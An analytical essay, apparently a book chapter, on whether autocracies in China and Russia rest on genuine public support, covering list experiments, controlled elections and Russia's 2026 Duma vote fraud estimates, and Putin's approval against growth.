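Wenfang Tang found the smallest gap, 4 points. Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick (2024) suspect that Tang's lists did not make people feel safe. Some of the harmless statements were about things others could check, such as attending a sports match every week, and interviewers elsewhere have seen respondents count the items on their fingers. The gap may also have grown because Xi's rule became more repressive after 2013, or because later researchers worked online. With so few studies, we can't separate these explanations.

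For a study published in 2022, Stephen Nicholson and Haifeng Huang ran a survey just after Xi removed the limit on presidential terms. Among people who took a side when asked directly, about 60 percent supported the change. The list experiment put their support at about 37 percent, but the margin of error was wide enough to include a majority. People who trusted the central government could apparently still doubt a particular decision.

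Carter, Carter and Schick also asked about protest. When asked directly, only 8 percent of those who said they would not protest against the government gave fear as the reason. When the question was asked in list form, about 40 percent of respondents said that fear kept them from protesting. The researchers treat even their lower estimates of support as an upper limit, because people who worry about online surveillance may not trust the list format either.

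*The shadow of social desirability bias* (Li, Lü and colleagues, 2026) is the most recently published of these studies and has the largest sample, with 12,156 respondents. It analyses a list experiment from a nationally representative face-to-face survey in 2015. One group said how many of four kinds of people they trusted (doctors, scientists, teachers and lawyers), while the other group's list also included county or district officials. Only 23.4 percent trusted the officials, compared with 37.8 percent in a separate survey a year earlier that asked directly. That gap is less reliable than the others, because the direct survey used a scale from 0 to 10 and the researchers chose to count 6 and above as trust.

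Truex concludes that the Party has broad support, but not the near-unanimous support it often claims. The list estimates of support for Xi, the central government and the political system range from about half of the public to almost nine tenths. Even the lowest estimate could satisfy the first premise of the argument for durable autocracy, because that premise does not require majority support. When opponents hide their views, they also discourage one another from acting. If 40 percent of people oppose the government but only 5 percent say so, each opponent will think that hardly anyone else would join a protest.

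A sincere answer may also express less support than it seems to. *Political Trust in China* (Lianjiang Li, 2025) argues that when Chinese citizens say they trust the government, they are expressing a "nonbinding hope". They can't withdraw their trust at an election, so they have little reason to treat it as a judgement with consequences.

### Fear or faulty method?

The gap between direct questions and lists measures falsification only if people count honestly and accurately. Researchers who study Russia have tested this most thoroughly. Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2023) describe list experiments that they first ran in early 2015 on national samples of about 1,600 people, in *Is Putin's popularity (still) real*. In one experiment, respondents who saw three politicians' names said they supported 1.11 of them on average, and those who also saw Vladimir Putin's name said they supported 1.92,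 which implies that 81 percent supported Putin. Across all the 2015 experiments, Putin's support was about 80 percent in the lists and about 87 percent in direct questions. The researchers concluded that his popularity was largely genuine.

They got different results when they repeated the work. In 2020 and 2021, Putin's support was 63 to 69 percent when people were asked directly and 40 to 54 percent in the list experiments. In June 2022, four months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the figures were 84 and 63 percent. Taken at face value, the 2022 gap means that about a fifth of Russians were hiding their opposition.

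But Frye and colleagues had also asked about Fidel Castro, the late Cuban leader, whom Russians can criticise without risk, so a list experiment should give the same result as a direct question. In March 2021, however, 56 percent supported him when asked directly and only 34 percent in list form. The gap for the late Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev was just as large. Frye and colleagues infer that people tend to undercount as a list gets longer, which they call artificial deflation. Random answering can't explain the gap for Castro, because it would pull the estimate from 56 percent towards 50, not down to 34.

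Subtracting Castro's gap from Putin's gives a rough correction for undercounting. In June 2022 Putin's gap was 21 points and Castro's was 14, which leaves 7 points of possible falsification. When the researchers used lists of statements instead of names, the gaps were 29 points for Putin and 31 for Castro, which leaves none. The correction assumes that people undercount equally for both men, and nobody knows whether they do. Frye and colleagues think Putin is probably about as popular as the polls suggest. Citing their work, *Revealed and Concealed Repression* (2025) notes that direct questions may sometimes be more accurate than the lists meant to correct them.

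Fear still seems to explain part of the gap. *Do Russians tell the truth when they say they support the war* (Chapkovski and Schaub, 2022) reports a survey of 3,000 Russians, conducted through an online work platform on 4 April 2022. Asked directly, 68 percent supported the actions of the Russian armed forces in Ukraine, compared with 53 percent in list form. Support fell from 66 to 46 percent among people who disliked taking risks, while the method made little difference among those more willing to take them. Undercounting alone should affect both groups about equally, unless cautious people are also worse at counting. The published version, *Solid support or secret dissent* (2022), reports a smaller overall gap, with 71 percent support when asked directly and 61 percent in list form.

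The wish to conform probably also matters. Schaub and Chapkovski found that people who got most of their news from television were far more likely than others to support the war when asked directly, but not when asked in list form. In China, Nicholson and Huang found that people who adjust their behaviour to impress others overstated their trust in the central government more than other people did.

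Nicholson and Huang's gaps also grow with the sensitivity of the question, from 5 points for local government to 14 for central government and 23 for the end of term limits. A constant tendency to undercount would have produced similar gaps on all three questions. Random answering might explain why the gap is larger for central than for local government, since it reduces the more popular answer by more, but it could not have lowered support for ending term limits from 60 percent to below 50.

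Applying the Russian correction directly to China would be a mistake. Frye and colleagues interviewed people face to face, while most of the Chinese list experiments took place online. Frye and colleagues also cite an online list experiment in Russia that erred in the opposite direction, overstating Putin's support. Some of the 25 to 30 points that Carter, Carter and Schick found for Xi may come from the method, but we don't know how many.

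### Does support follow performance?

The Ash Center's surveys offer some evidence that genuine support rests at least partly on results, and not only on nationalism, propaganda or habit. Between 2005 and 2011, the share of villagers with basic medical insurance rose from 32 to 82.8 percent. Satisfaction with government rose fastest among poorer people and in inland regions, which the new social programmes were meant to help. Cunningham and colleagues found that these differences largely disappeared after accounting for local social spending, roads and the income gap between town and country, so better services may explain much of the rise. They also warn that people used to rising living standards will expect them to keep rising, as in the model of expectations.

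All of this evidence comes from direct questions, however, and Li and colleagues got different results when they used a list experiment. People with health insurance or a pension reported more trust in county officials when asked directly, but the list experiment found no such link. It also found that people with higher household incomes trusted county officials less. If people who benefit from a programme are also more inclined to overstate their trust in officials, a direct survey will make the programme look more popular than it is.

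The researchers then estimated the effect of a new rural pension in three ways that should cancel out flattery. First, they compared the same people's answers before and after they began to receive it. Someone who always exaggerates by the same amount will not seem to change, so any change in their answers should be real. They also compared people just below and just above 60, the age at which most recipients qualify, and places that introduced the pension at different times. The estimated effect on trust in county officials was close to zero in all three comparisons.

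This finding is a serious problem for the claim that welfare earns the Party legitimacy, but it may not apply to the central government. Villagers may be grateful to Beijing for their pensions and still distrust the officials who pay them out. The finding also doesn't show whether growth itself builds support. Truex reports that growth in a person's own income is a particularly important driver of support for the regime.

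The widest evidence comes from *The Popularity of Authoritarian Leaders* (Guriev and Treisman, 2020), which used Gallup polls from more than 140 countries between 2006 and 2016. Gallup asked people whether they approved of the way their country's leadership was doing its job. Economic performance affected approval in autocracies as it did in democracies, and people's views of the economy roughly tracked the official indicators. Autocrats, unlike democratic leaders, also gained approval when people felt safer from crime and disorder.

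Fear could have inflated approval in these polls too. If it did, approval should be higher where repression is harsher. But among milder autocracies, which rely more on managing information than on terror, Guriev and Treisman found that approval was lower where repression was harsher. They could not rule out falsified answers in openly brutal dictatorships.

They also found that autocrats were more popular where they censored the media covertly, but that their ratings fell when citizens noticed the censorship. This fits the account in *Informational Autocrats* (Guriev and Treisman, 2019), in which rulers survive by convincing the public that they are competent. Highly educated people are harder to convince, and in autocracies they tend to be more critical of the government. In China, though, Carter, Carter and Schick's list experiments showed somewhat more support among graduates.

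An experiment in China, reported in *Political Persuasion in the Information Age* (Fisman, Li and Miao, 2025), confirms that information can change how people act towards the government. The researchers showed people short videos about a proposed public security law. Without the videos, about 11 percent were willing to send the government critical feedback. Nationalist videos cut that share by 4.8 percentage points, and critical videos raised it by 6.6. An autocracy that controls what people watch can therefore win more support than its performance alone would earn, at least for a while.

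### From pessimism to opposition?

The Ash Center's published surveys end in 2016, before the pandemic and the property slump. More recent surveys show that many Chinese people no longer believe their society is fair. *Getting Ahead in Today's China* (Alisky, Rozelle and Whyte, 2025) compares national surveys from 2004, 2009 and 2014 with three from 2023, which covered more than 32,000 people (Feng, *Perceptions of 'making it big' have waned in China, survey shows*). In the earlier surveys, an average of 61.6 percent agreed that hard work is always rewarded. In 2023, 28 percent agreed, 31.3 percent disagreed and the rest took neither side.

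Alisky and colleagues also found that people had become more likely to blame poverty on unequal opportunities and less likely to blame it on a lack of individual merit. People also expected their own incomes to grow more slowly. This matters for performance legitimacy because the Party has long offered the chance to move up through exams, jobs and property. Someone who thinks connections decide who succeeds may give the government less credit for growth, even if her own income is still rising.

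Respondents to a later poll were much more positive. *Chinese Public Broadly Confident in China's Economy* (Dong, Kafura and colleagues) reports on telephone interviews with 1,002 adults between April and June 2025. About 84 percent said the economy was doing well, and 61 percent said it had improved over the past year. They were more restrained about their own finances. Within a year, 43 percent expected their finances to improve and 8 percent expected them to get worse. Among people who had not finished high school, only 27 percent expected an improvement.

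The two sets of results are compatible, because people can think the economy is growing and still believe that its rewards go to the well connected. Respondents may also be less frank about the national economy, since criticising it over the phone comes close to criticising the government. Dong and colleagues recommend some scepticism because of self-censorship. The answers about household finances are probably more reliable.

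Pessimism about fairness has not visibly turned into opposition to the regime. Many young people have changed their own lives instead. Gao (2026), in *China's Vibe Shift*, describes some who have moved to smaller cities or taken up manual or rural work. Others compete harder for state jobs. Asia Society's *Can Beijing Contain Public Frustration over High Inequality*, an outlook for 2026, reports that 3.41 million people qualified to sit the civil service exams in 2025, and attributes the rush to fear of being left outside the system rather than faith in it. It forecast that mass unrest would remain unlikely in 2026 because the security services could stop people from organising and the elite showed no sign of splitting.

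There is opposition in China, but we can't tell whether the slowdown caused it. In an online study described by Truex, Haemin Jee and Tongtong Zhang protected respondents' anonymity and found that about 42 percent opposed the current authoritarian system. About half of them also rejected multi-party democracy, often because their own status depended on the state. Jee and Zhang's figure is for a single point in time, and Alisky and colleagues measured views of inequality, not private support for the Party. To show that pessimism was becoming opposition, researchers would have to track both in the same population for several years.

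Truex expects the Party to have enough support to survive a crisis, but he thinks a successor to Xi could build on the discontent to win backing for moderate reforms.

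## Why autocracies hold elections they control

Surveys leave a lot of doubt about how many people accept an autocracy, and a free election would remove most of it. Autocrats won't risk a free election for the top office, yet most hold elections of some kind. In the 57 countries that V-Dem classifies as electoral autocracies, several parties compete for national office. Such elections are expensive and sometimes bring huge crowds onto the streets, so rulers must expect to benefit from them.

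### From a single candidate to an unfair contest

Controlled elections differ in how much choice they offer. Soviet voters usually received a ballot with one name, which they could accept or cross out. Vietnam's Communist Party lets approved candidates compete for seats in the National Assembly but allows no other party. Russia allows several parties but keeps serious opponents of the government off the ballot.

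In the least controlled of these elections, the opposition can win. Levitsky and Way (2002), in *Elections Without Democracy*, called regimes that hold such elections competitive authoritarian. Opposition parties contest seriously for power, but on a playing field tilted heavily against them. Levitsky and Way (2010), in *Competitive Authoritarianism*, described this competition as "real but unfair". In Malaysia, for example, the same coalition won every national election from independence in 1957 until it lost in 2018.

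Countries can move along this scale. Russia's Communists had a real chance of winning the presidency in 1996. Thirty years later, The Moscow Times' *United Russia Wins Record State Duma Majority* (2026) described the outcome of a parliamentary election as "all but predetermined".

Levitsky and Way's *The New Competitive Authoritarianism* gives two reasons why many autocrats still tolerate real competition. These autocrats lack the police and the organisation to shut it down, and no alternative to multiparty elections has much legitimacy anywhere in the world. Better technology of control could remove the first reason but not the second.

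### How rulers control the result

Autocracies control elections first by limiting who can run. Russian Election Monitor's *Statement on the Russian election 2026* (2026) reports that parties put forward 27 percent fewer lists for the September 2026 election to the State Duma, Russia's lower house, than in 2021, and that the number of people nominating themselves fell by more than half. The authorities removed many of the remaining challengers during the campaign, mainly through fines for "extremism" and criminal cases for discrediting the army. The Supreme Court struck off Yabloko, the only party on the federal ballot that openly opposed the war in Ukraine.

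Rulers also control what voters hear. By 2026 virtually all of Russia's independent media worked from exile, and the state blocked their websites. Levitsky and Way's *Why Democracy Needs a Level Playing Field* argues that parties without access to media or money may collapse between elections or let the government buy them off. The ruler can then win without the kind of fraud or violence that would damage his standing abroad.

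Public money and jobs can give even voters who dislike the ruling party a practical reason to support it. In Mexico under the Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI), for example, towns that elected the opposition risked losing federal funds.

Some governments pressure individual voters, and state employees are the easiest to reach. Before the 2026 vote, the Kremlin told state corporations and public institutions to get their staff to the polls. Meduza's *Russia’s State Duma election delivered record turnout and a landslide* (2026) describes how managers appointed "brigade leaders" to check on small groups of colleagues. At one Moscow institution, the names of non-voters appeared in a staff group chat. In the far eastern city of Khabarovsk, schools entered employees' phone numbers in a database without their consent, and each employee had to call a set number after voting. A teachers' union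 organiser there said school staff also had to send the principal a photo of their completed ballot. Officials gave these orders only verbally so that they could later call them recommendations, according to Meduza's *Russian officials entered public-sector employees’ data into an electronic database* (2026).

Officials have a last chance to change the result during the count, when they can stuff ballot boxes, move votes from one party to another or write a new tally sheet. The election analyst Ivan Shukshin said after the 2026 vote that officials in Moscow were rewriting tally sheets on a large scale. One of his examples, in Meduza's *Election analyst Ivan Shukshin says Moscow precinct results are being rewritten* (2026), is a polling station whose original sheet gave United Russia, the ruling party, only 21.5 percent.

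### What rulers gain

Egorov and Sonin (2024) write in *Authoritarian Institutions* that dictators use elections to gather information, discipline officials, realign their coalitions and project strength. Elections also let dictators share out rewards and claim the people's consent.

The best-known argument that ruling parties use elections to project strength comes from the political scientist Beatriz Magaloni's work on Mexico. An ambitious politician inside the ruling party can always leave and run against it. If the party usually wins 52 percent of the vote, a defector who takes a few points with him could beat it. If it wins 75 percent, he has no hope and is better off waiting his turn. The party therefore wants high turnout and a far bigger majority than it needs to govern. The history of the PRI, Mexico's ruling party at the time, fits this argument. Its worst split came in 1987, during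 a long economic crisis, and the politician who led it nearly won the presidency the next year.

Even a landslide that everyone knows was rigged can deter rivals. It is little evidence of the ruler's popularity, but it shows that thousands of officials will break the law when the ruler needs them to.

Elections can also show rulers where people are discontented. A fall in the ruling party's vote in one province reveals a problem that local officials might have hidden. Some of the best evidence that autocrats act on such signals comes from a 2015 cross-country study by the political scientist Michael Miller, which found that autocracies spent more on education and welfare and less on the military after ruling parties lost ground in elections. But when officials coerce voters and pad the count to meet a target, they hide the discontent that the election might have revealed.

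Autocracies use seats in parliament to share out spoils. In a 2014 study of China's legislature, Truex found that a seat for a company's chief executive was worth about 1.5 percentage points a year in extra returns to the company, mostly because the seat improved its reputation. Russia's new Duma has 46 members who took part in the war, according to Meduza's *United Russia won 349 of 450 seats in Russia's new State Duma* (2026). Loyal opposition parties also get a share. With 95 percent of the 2026 ballots counted, A Just Russia had 4.96 percent of the vote, just short of the 5 percent it needed for party-list seats (Xinhua, *Russian ruling party wins State Duma election*, 2026). Later that day, officials announced that it had passed the threshold. According to Meduza's *Russian state officials say ruling party United Russia won 58%* (2026), fraud for United Russia had nearly pushed this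 loyal opposition party out of parliament, so someone had to add votes to its tally.

Elections also help rulers manage their own officials. After December 2004, Russia's governors organised national elections knowing that the president could remove them. Koenig (2019) studied fraud in seven national elections before and after this change, on the premise that governors the president had appointed had less need to prove their worth than those he had inherited. Governors who need to prove their worth may produce more votes than the Kremlin wants. A strategist who works with the Kremlin told Meduza that turnout just over 50 percent would have been enough in 2026 and would have brought fewer complaints. Officials reported 59 percent, the highest since 2011.

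### Stolen votes and surprise defeats

Economic growth may make elections more dangerous for a ruler. In *Economic Development and Democracy: An Electoral Connection* (2015), Knutsen, Gerring and colleagues examined the parts of democracy separately, using data covering more than two centuries. Income per head was robustly associated only with measures focused on clean multiparty elections. Its links to other parts, such as civil liberties and limits on the executive, were weak or absent.

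Their explanation has three steps:

1. Development gives citizens more power relative to their rulers. People who are richer, better educated and concentrated in cities can organise more easily, and their votes cost more to buy.
2. It also makes losing office less painful. Members of parliament earn about 14 times the average income in poor countries but only three times in rich ones, where former leaders can also find well-paid work elsewhere.
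3. Citizens can use their greater power only if they act together, and an election gives them an occasion. The stakes are high, everybody is watching, and the announcement of the result tells all those who feel cheated when to act.

Stealing a national election creates such an occasion, but restricting free speech doesn't have to. A government can arrest a few people at a time, in secret or while the public is paying attention to something else.

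If this is right, growth threatens autocracies that hold multiparty elections more than those that do not. Knutsen and colleagues think that development may do more to protect existing elections than to create new ones. The theory may also help explain why Treisman found that income has a larger effect on contested elections than on liberal democracy.

A stolen election gives people a reason and a time to protest, but the protests don't always succeed. Protesters overturned fraudulent results in Serbia in 2000 and Ukraine in 2004. In Belarus in 2020, President Alexander Lukashenko claimed about 80 percent of the vote, and the police crushed the enormous protests that followed. In Venezuela in 2024, the opposition collected and published tally sheets from most polling stations, which showed that its candidate had won by a wide margin. The security forces stayed loyal to President Nicolás Maduro,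 and he began another term.

Rulers can also lose because they misjudge the public. In 1989, Poland's communists agreed to open about a third of the seats in the lower house and all of a new senate to competition. The opposition movement Solidarity won all the contested seats in the lower house and 99 of the 100 in the senate. The communists had kept a guaranteed majority in the lower house, but within three months Poland had a non-communist prime minister.

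### Russia from 2011 to 2026

Fraud in Russian elections is unusually well documented. For the Duma election of December 2011, Rubin Enikolopov and colleagues arranged for independent observers at 156 of Moscow's 3,164 polling stations. The stations were chosen at random, so any large difference in results between them and the rest must have come from the observers' presence. United Russia's official share in the city was 47 percent, but the researchers estimated its true share at 36 percent or less. According to the abstract, reproduced on Caltech's election blog, fraud added "at least" 11 points. The figure is a minimum because officials may have cheated in front of some observers too.

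Fraud on that scale could have decided who controlled parliament. According to Princeton University's *Field experiment finds significant electoral fraud in Moscow* (2013), United Russia would have lost its majority if its vote had been 5 points lower nationwide. But Moscow may not have been typical. *Election observer effects* reports a second experiment during the same election, in which 768 observers in 21 Russian cities had only small effects on turnout and the ruling party's vote. Either those cities had less fraud, or observers were worse at preventing it. Zakharov's *2011 Russian legislative elections* (2012) cites a separate nationwide estimate of 12 million fraudulent votes, or 18 percent of those cast.

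Tens of thousands of people gathered in Moscow in December 2011 to demand fair elections, in the largest protests since the early 1990s. As concessions, the government brought back elections for governors and put webcams in polling stations for the presidential election in March 2012. Putin won that election comfortably, and parliament then raised the penalties for unauthorised protests. The state has since dismantled most of what had made the 2011 fraud visible. The monitoring movement Golos shut down in 2025, after a court jailed one of its leaders.

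Online voting makes fraud harder to detect because observers cannot watch the count as they can watch a ballot box, and there are no paper ballots to recount. In Moscow in 2021, several opposition candidates led on the paper count and lost once officials added the online votes. On the first day of the 2026 election, 2.8 million people voted online, 70 percent of those registered to do so, according to Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *Дистанционно проголосовали 70% избирателей* (2026). Radio Svoboda reports in *Бюджетники рассказывают о давлении перед выборами в Думу* that public employees who complained of pressure before the vote usually said their managers wanted them to vote online.

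To estimate fraud in paper votes, analysts use a method that the physicist Sergey Shpilkin developed. Stuffing ballots for one party raises both the turnout at a polling station and that party's share of the vote. On a graph of turnout against vote share, ordinary stations form a cloud, and stations with stuffed ballots form a "comet tail" stretching towards high turnout and a high share for the ruling party. Analysts use the cloud to estimate how many votes the party would have won honestly, and treat the excess as suspect.

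Nikolaeva and Khairutdinov (2026), in *About 60% of Paper Votes for United Russia Might be Fabricated*, applied the method to the 2026 election and estimated that 18 million of United Russia's roughly 30 million paper votes were fabricated. The party officially won 58 percent of the overall vote. If it won the same share on paper, the official count included about 52 million paper ballots. Subtracting the estimated 18 million fabricated votes leaves the party with about 12 million of 34 million, or roughly 35 percent of the paper vote.

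The method misses votes that officials moved from one party to another and results they invented. It also needs a reasonable number of honest stations. In the 2024 presidential election, which Putin officially won with 87 percent, the cloud of ordinary stations disappeared. Meduza's *Proof that Russia’s 2026 State Duma elections were the dirtiest parliamentary elections* (2026) found that the cloud was visible again in 2026 but much smaller than in 2021, and that its centre had moved from about 30 percent for United Russia to about 35. This agrees with the other estimate but does not independently confirm it, because both rely on the same stations. Leonid Volkov, of the opposition's Anti-Corruption Foundation, doubts that enough honest stations remained for the method to work.

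Even if 35 percent is right, it would not show how United Russia would do in a free election, because voters could choose only among parties the Kremlin had allowed to run. The official result gave United Russia a record 349 of the 450 seats.

### China's indirect congresses

China avoids this kind of election. Citizens vote directly only for deputies to township and county people's congresses. Those deputies choose the congress at the next level up, and so on to the National People's Congress in Beijing, which has almost 3,000 members. Local Party committees vet the candidates and have harassed many independents who tried to run, including in 2011.

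China's system keeps some of the benefits of controlled elections. The Party can reward business owners and other useful allies with seats, and it learns something from local votes about which of its candidates people respect. It gives up a national landslide that might deter rivals, but it also avoids a single national result that could give discontented citizens in different provinces the same reason to protest at the same time. If Knutsen and colleagues are right, this may be one reason China has grown so much richer without an electoral crisis.

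### Consent, or an advertisement for results?

A ruler who wins an election can claim that the people chose him. If citizens believe this claim, the election gives him procedural legitimacy, which could outlast an economic slump. But the election might only advertise the government's results, in which case it would add little legitimacy once those results got worse.

An experiment by Reuter and Szakonyi (2021) helps distinguish these possibilities. In a nationally representative survey after Russia's 2016 Duma election, they asked people about a hypothetical United Russia candidate and told a random subset that he had committed fraud. This reduced support for him, most of all among the regime's strongest supporters. Those supporters were more likely to have believed that Russian elections were fair, while other voters already expected cheating.

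If people cared only about results, news of fraud should have mattered less, since fraud has no direct bearing on roads or wages. At least some of Putin's supporters therefore seem to value choosing their rulers fairly. Some may instead have concluded that a candidate who cheats would also be a bad administrator. The candidate was also hypothetical, and people might make excuses for a real one. Still, the result suggests that controlled elections can give a regime legitimacy separate from its performance, as long as supporters don't find out how much control there was. If they do, the supporters the regime needs most are the most likely to withdraw their support.

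### AI in controlled elections

AI had only a small documented role in Russia's 2026 election. Xinhua's *Russia's election commission deploys first-ever AI assistant for vote hotline* (2026) reports that the commission used a generative AI assistant called Sashenka, which could handle 1,000 calls at once, to answer voters' questions by phone. Kalinina's *Комитет Думы одобрил запрет на ИИ-образы людей в предвыборной агитации* reports that a parliamentary committee backed a ban on AI-generated images of people in campaign material, with an exception for candidates. A month before the vote, *Почему нейросети не будут массово использовать в агитации накануне выборов* (2026), in the business newspaper Vedomosti, predicted little mass use of AI in campaigning but described the technology as a tool for fighting opponents. The systems that tracked public employees used phone calls, group chats and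 scannable codes, and none of the reports mentions AI.

The head of the election commission, Ella Pamfilova, warned that intruders could use AI to replace live video from a polling station with invented scenes in real time (Mamrov, 2026, *В ЦИК рассказали, как аферисты подменяют трансляции с избирательного участка*). She may be right, but officials can also use the warning to dismiss genuine footage of ballot stuffing.

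Opponents of electoral autocracies have used AI as well. Imran Khan, Pakistan's jailed former prime minister, used an AI clone of his voice to address supporters before and after the 2024 election. Venezuelan journalists used AI-generated newsreaders that year so that the police could not identify the presenters.

AI could also give rulers some of the information they now get from elections, as Yabloko's short campaign suggests. The authorities had registered the party, presumably because they expected it to remain marginal after winning just 1.34 percent in 2021. Visits to its website, internet searches for it and its poll ratings then rose sharply. Russian Election Monitor thinks the Kremlin had underestimated anti-war feeling. The Supreme Court removed the party in August, more than a month before the vote. Ordinary monitoring had revealed the discontent earlier than an election would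 have, without a published result that might have encouraged other opponents of the war. AI could do such monitoring more cheaply and in more detail.

But people were responding to a party they thought they could vote for. If Yabloko had never been on the ballot, the surge might not have happened, and monitoring would have missed much of its support. People who know that the state reads their messages may also hide their views, as they do in surveys. A secret ballot protects them, so a ruler could learn things from an honest local election that surveillance cannot reveal. Russian officials lost much of that advantage when they demanded photos of completed ballots.

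Elections give an autocrat seats to hand out, a test of his governors' loyalty and a claim to have been chosen. Better polling would provide none of these, so an autocrat who wants them is more likely to use AI alongside elections than in place of them, for instance to predict which candidates he can safely allow to run.

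## Russia: what replaces growth when growth stops

Russia can help test whether an autocracy that won support through economic growth falls when that growth ends. Its economy grew by about 7 percent a year from 1999 to 2008 and has grown much more slowly since. Vladimir Putin, who came to power in 1999, still rules, and the state controls speech and opposition far more tightly than it did when the boom ended.

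McFaul and Stoner-Weiss, in *Mission to Moscow*, describe the conventional explanation for Putin's popularity. In the 1990s the economy shrank and the state barely governed. Under Putin order returned and people lived better, so the loss of political freedom seemed a necessary sacrifice. Putin got the credit for the boom, though rising oil prices and recovery from the Soviet collapse explain much of it.

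### When approval followed the economy

*Presidential Popularity in a Hybrid Regime* (Treisman 2011) tested this explanation on approval ratings since 1991. Boris Yeltsin's decline and Putin's popularity both closely followed Russians' views of the economy. Wars, terrorist attacks and media manipulation also mattered, but economic conditions explained most of the difference between the two presidents' ratings.

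According to the Carnegie Endowment (2011), Treisman argued that Russians' views of the economy generally reflected real wages, demand for labour and unpaid wages. None of these depends on liking Putin, which weakens the objection that people praise the economy because they like him. Television coverage may also persuade people that the economy is doing well, and Treisman conceded that propaganda had sometimes distorted their views.

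The link between Putin's approval and people's views of the economy broke in 2011. Treisman (2014) reports in *Putin's popularity since 2010* that Putin's approval fell from 79 percent in December 2010 to 63 percent in December 2011, although views of the economy hardly changed. Mass protests over election fraud took place that same month. Putin's ratings then settled in the 60s while the protests dwindled, according to Good Authority.

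The table compares official growth figures, rounded and in some cases revised, with approval ratings from the Levada Center, Russia's last major independent pollster. Russians may overstate their support, so changes in the ratings are more informative than their level.

| Date of poll | Growth that year | Approve of Putin |
|---|---|---|
| September 2008 | 5.2% | 88% |
| December 2010 | 4.5% | 79% |
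| December 2011 | 4.3% | 63% |
| November 2013 | 1.8% | 61% |
| June 2014 | 0.7% | 86% |
| June 2015 | −2.0% | 89% |
| April 2018 | 2.8% | 82% |
| September 2018 | 2.8% | 67% |
| February 2022 | −1.4% | 71% |
| March 2022 | −1.4% | 83% |
| December 2025 | 1.0% | 85% |
| July 2026 | 0.8% (January to September) | 74% |

Since 2010, Putin's approval has not closely followed economic growth. His rating fell 16 points in 2011, when growth was above 4 percent, and peaked in 2015, during a recession.

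### Crimea and the pension reform

Russia annexed Crimea from Ukraine in March 2014, and Putin's approval rose by about 20 points. As the ruble fell and Russians lost jobs and foreign holidays, the Kennan Institute observed that the economy no longer seemed to drive people's opinion of their government.

Most of this support was probably sincere. Frye and colleagues used list experiments in early 2015 to estimate it at about 80 percent. Samuel Greene and Graeme Robertson surveyed Russians shortly before and after the annexation and found that they felt more pride, hope and trust in their leaders afterwards. Re: Russia's *How Much Has The Bubble of Support Deflated?* points out that ratings rose for every branch of government, and even for some economic prospects. It describes a bandwagon effect, in which some Russians' enthusiasm encouraged others to join what looked like a triumphant majority.

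Experiments by Noah Buckley and colleagues, which Re: Russia cites, support the idea of a bandwagon effect. Giving Russians different information about how popular Putin was changed how many said they supported him, and list experiments suggested that the change was genuine. Popularity can therefore partly sustain itself, but a visible fall could also lead to further falls.

The Crimea effect lasted about four years. In June 2018 the government announced that it would raise the retirement age, which Putin had promised in 2005 not to do while he was president. His approval rating in Levada's polls fell from 79 percent in May to 67 percent in September, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Is Putin Less Popular?* (2018). Russians had overlooked a recession, but they reacted strongly to losing a specific benefit. National pride had not stopped them from judging what the government delivered,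 at least when they could easily see who was responsible.

### The war economy

Approval jumped again after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, but with less enthusiasm this time. Re: Russia reports that the ruble lost a third of its value in the first month of the war, that the central bank limited withdrawals of foreign currency and that several hundred thousand people left the country. In March the state made it a crime to oppose the war publicly. Yet the share of Russians who told Levada that the country was going in the right direction rose by half.

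Military spending then brought back growth. BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, estimates that government spending has risen by an average of 15 percent a year since 2022, and that about a fifth of it now goes to the war. The economy grew by 4.1 percent in 2023 and 4.9 percent in 2024. But by 2025 Russia had run out of spare workers and production capacity, Alexandra Prokopenko of the Carnegie Russia Eurasia Center told The Moscow Times.

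Growth fell to 1 percent in 2025, and consumer prices averaged 9 percent higher than in 2024, according to BOFIT's *Russian economy lost steam in 2025* (2026). War-related industries kept expanding while the rest of the economy stagnated or shrank. The official statistics agency estimated growth at 1.3 percent in the second quarter of 2026 and 1 percent in the third (RIA Novosti's *Росстат оценил рост ВВП в III квартале на один процент*, 2026). On 1 December, Putin said the economy had grown 0.8 percent in the first nine months and unemployment was at a record low of 2.2 percent (Xinhua's *Russia's GDP grows 0.8 pct in first 9 months of 2026*, 2026). Inflation had slowed to 6 percent by August, but BOFIT expects growth of only half a percent in both 2027 and 2028.

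Putin's approval did not fall as soon as growth slowed. It was still 85 percent at the end of 2025 (Aris, *Putin ends 2025 with high approval ratings*, 2026). By April 2026 it had fallen to 79 percent, and in June it dropped to 74 percent, the steepest monthly fall since the mobilisation of September 2022 (NV, *Putin's approval slides 5 percentage points in one month*, 2026). A nationwide fuel crisis had begun early that month. Approval was still 74 percent in July (NeMoskva, 2026).

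The public mood has since improved, though growth has not picked up. The share of Russians who thought the country was going in the right direction rose by 8 points between July and September and was still 60 percent in October, according to the Levada Center's *Рейтинги октября 2026 года* (2026). The center's *Рейтинги ноября 2026 года* (2026) reports that the share was 57 percent in November and that ratings of the authorities had improved somewhat in recent months.

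The state pollster VTsIOM's figures also seem to show a recovery. Its approval rating for Putin fell to 65.6 percent in April (Reuters' *Putin's approval rating falls to lowest since before Ukraine war*, 2026), and Vedomosti reported 72.3 percent for mid-November. But the two figures are hard to compare because VTsIOM switched in between from telephone interviews to a mix of telephone and face-to-face ones.

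The slow decline is roughly what the model of expectations predicts. Real wages rose by about 9 percent in 2024 and were still rising by about 4 percent a year in the second quarter of 2026. People who expected the 2024 pace to continue could be disappointed even though they were earning more. The model cannot explain the jumps in approval in 2014 and 2022.

### Nationalism, repression or money?

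There are three main explanations of how Putin's regime has survived without sustained growth. Nationalism may have replaced growth as a reason to support the regime, repression may have made support less necessary, or war spending may have restored incomes for the groups that matter most.

The nationalist explanation fits 2014 best, because support rose immediately, during an economic slowdown, and was largely sincere. It fits 2026 less well. The Levada Center's *Конфликт с Украиной в сентябре 2026 года* (2026) found that seven in ten Russians supported the military's actions, but that two thirds wanted peace talks and fewer than half were following events closely. Most would back Putin if he ended the war that week, but only a third would if he gave back annexed territory. Nationalism still limits the peace terms the public would accept, but DW's *Putin faces falling popularity as Russian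 economy slows* (2026) reports that analysts think the war no longer makes him more popular.

Repression is a more plausible explanation for part of the jump in 2022. Re: Russia reports that critics of the authorities were at least twice as likely as loyalists to think that answering a pollster was risky. Before the invasion, about 40 percent of Levada's respondents said they had voted for United Russia in 2021, but afterwards more than 50 percent said so. Either people were misreporting their votes or fewer critics were agreeing to take part, and Re: Russia considers the second more likely. But fear alone cannot explain why approval fell in 2026, when the state was no less repressive.

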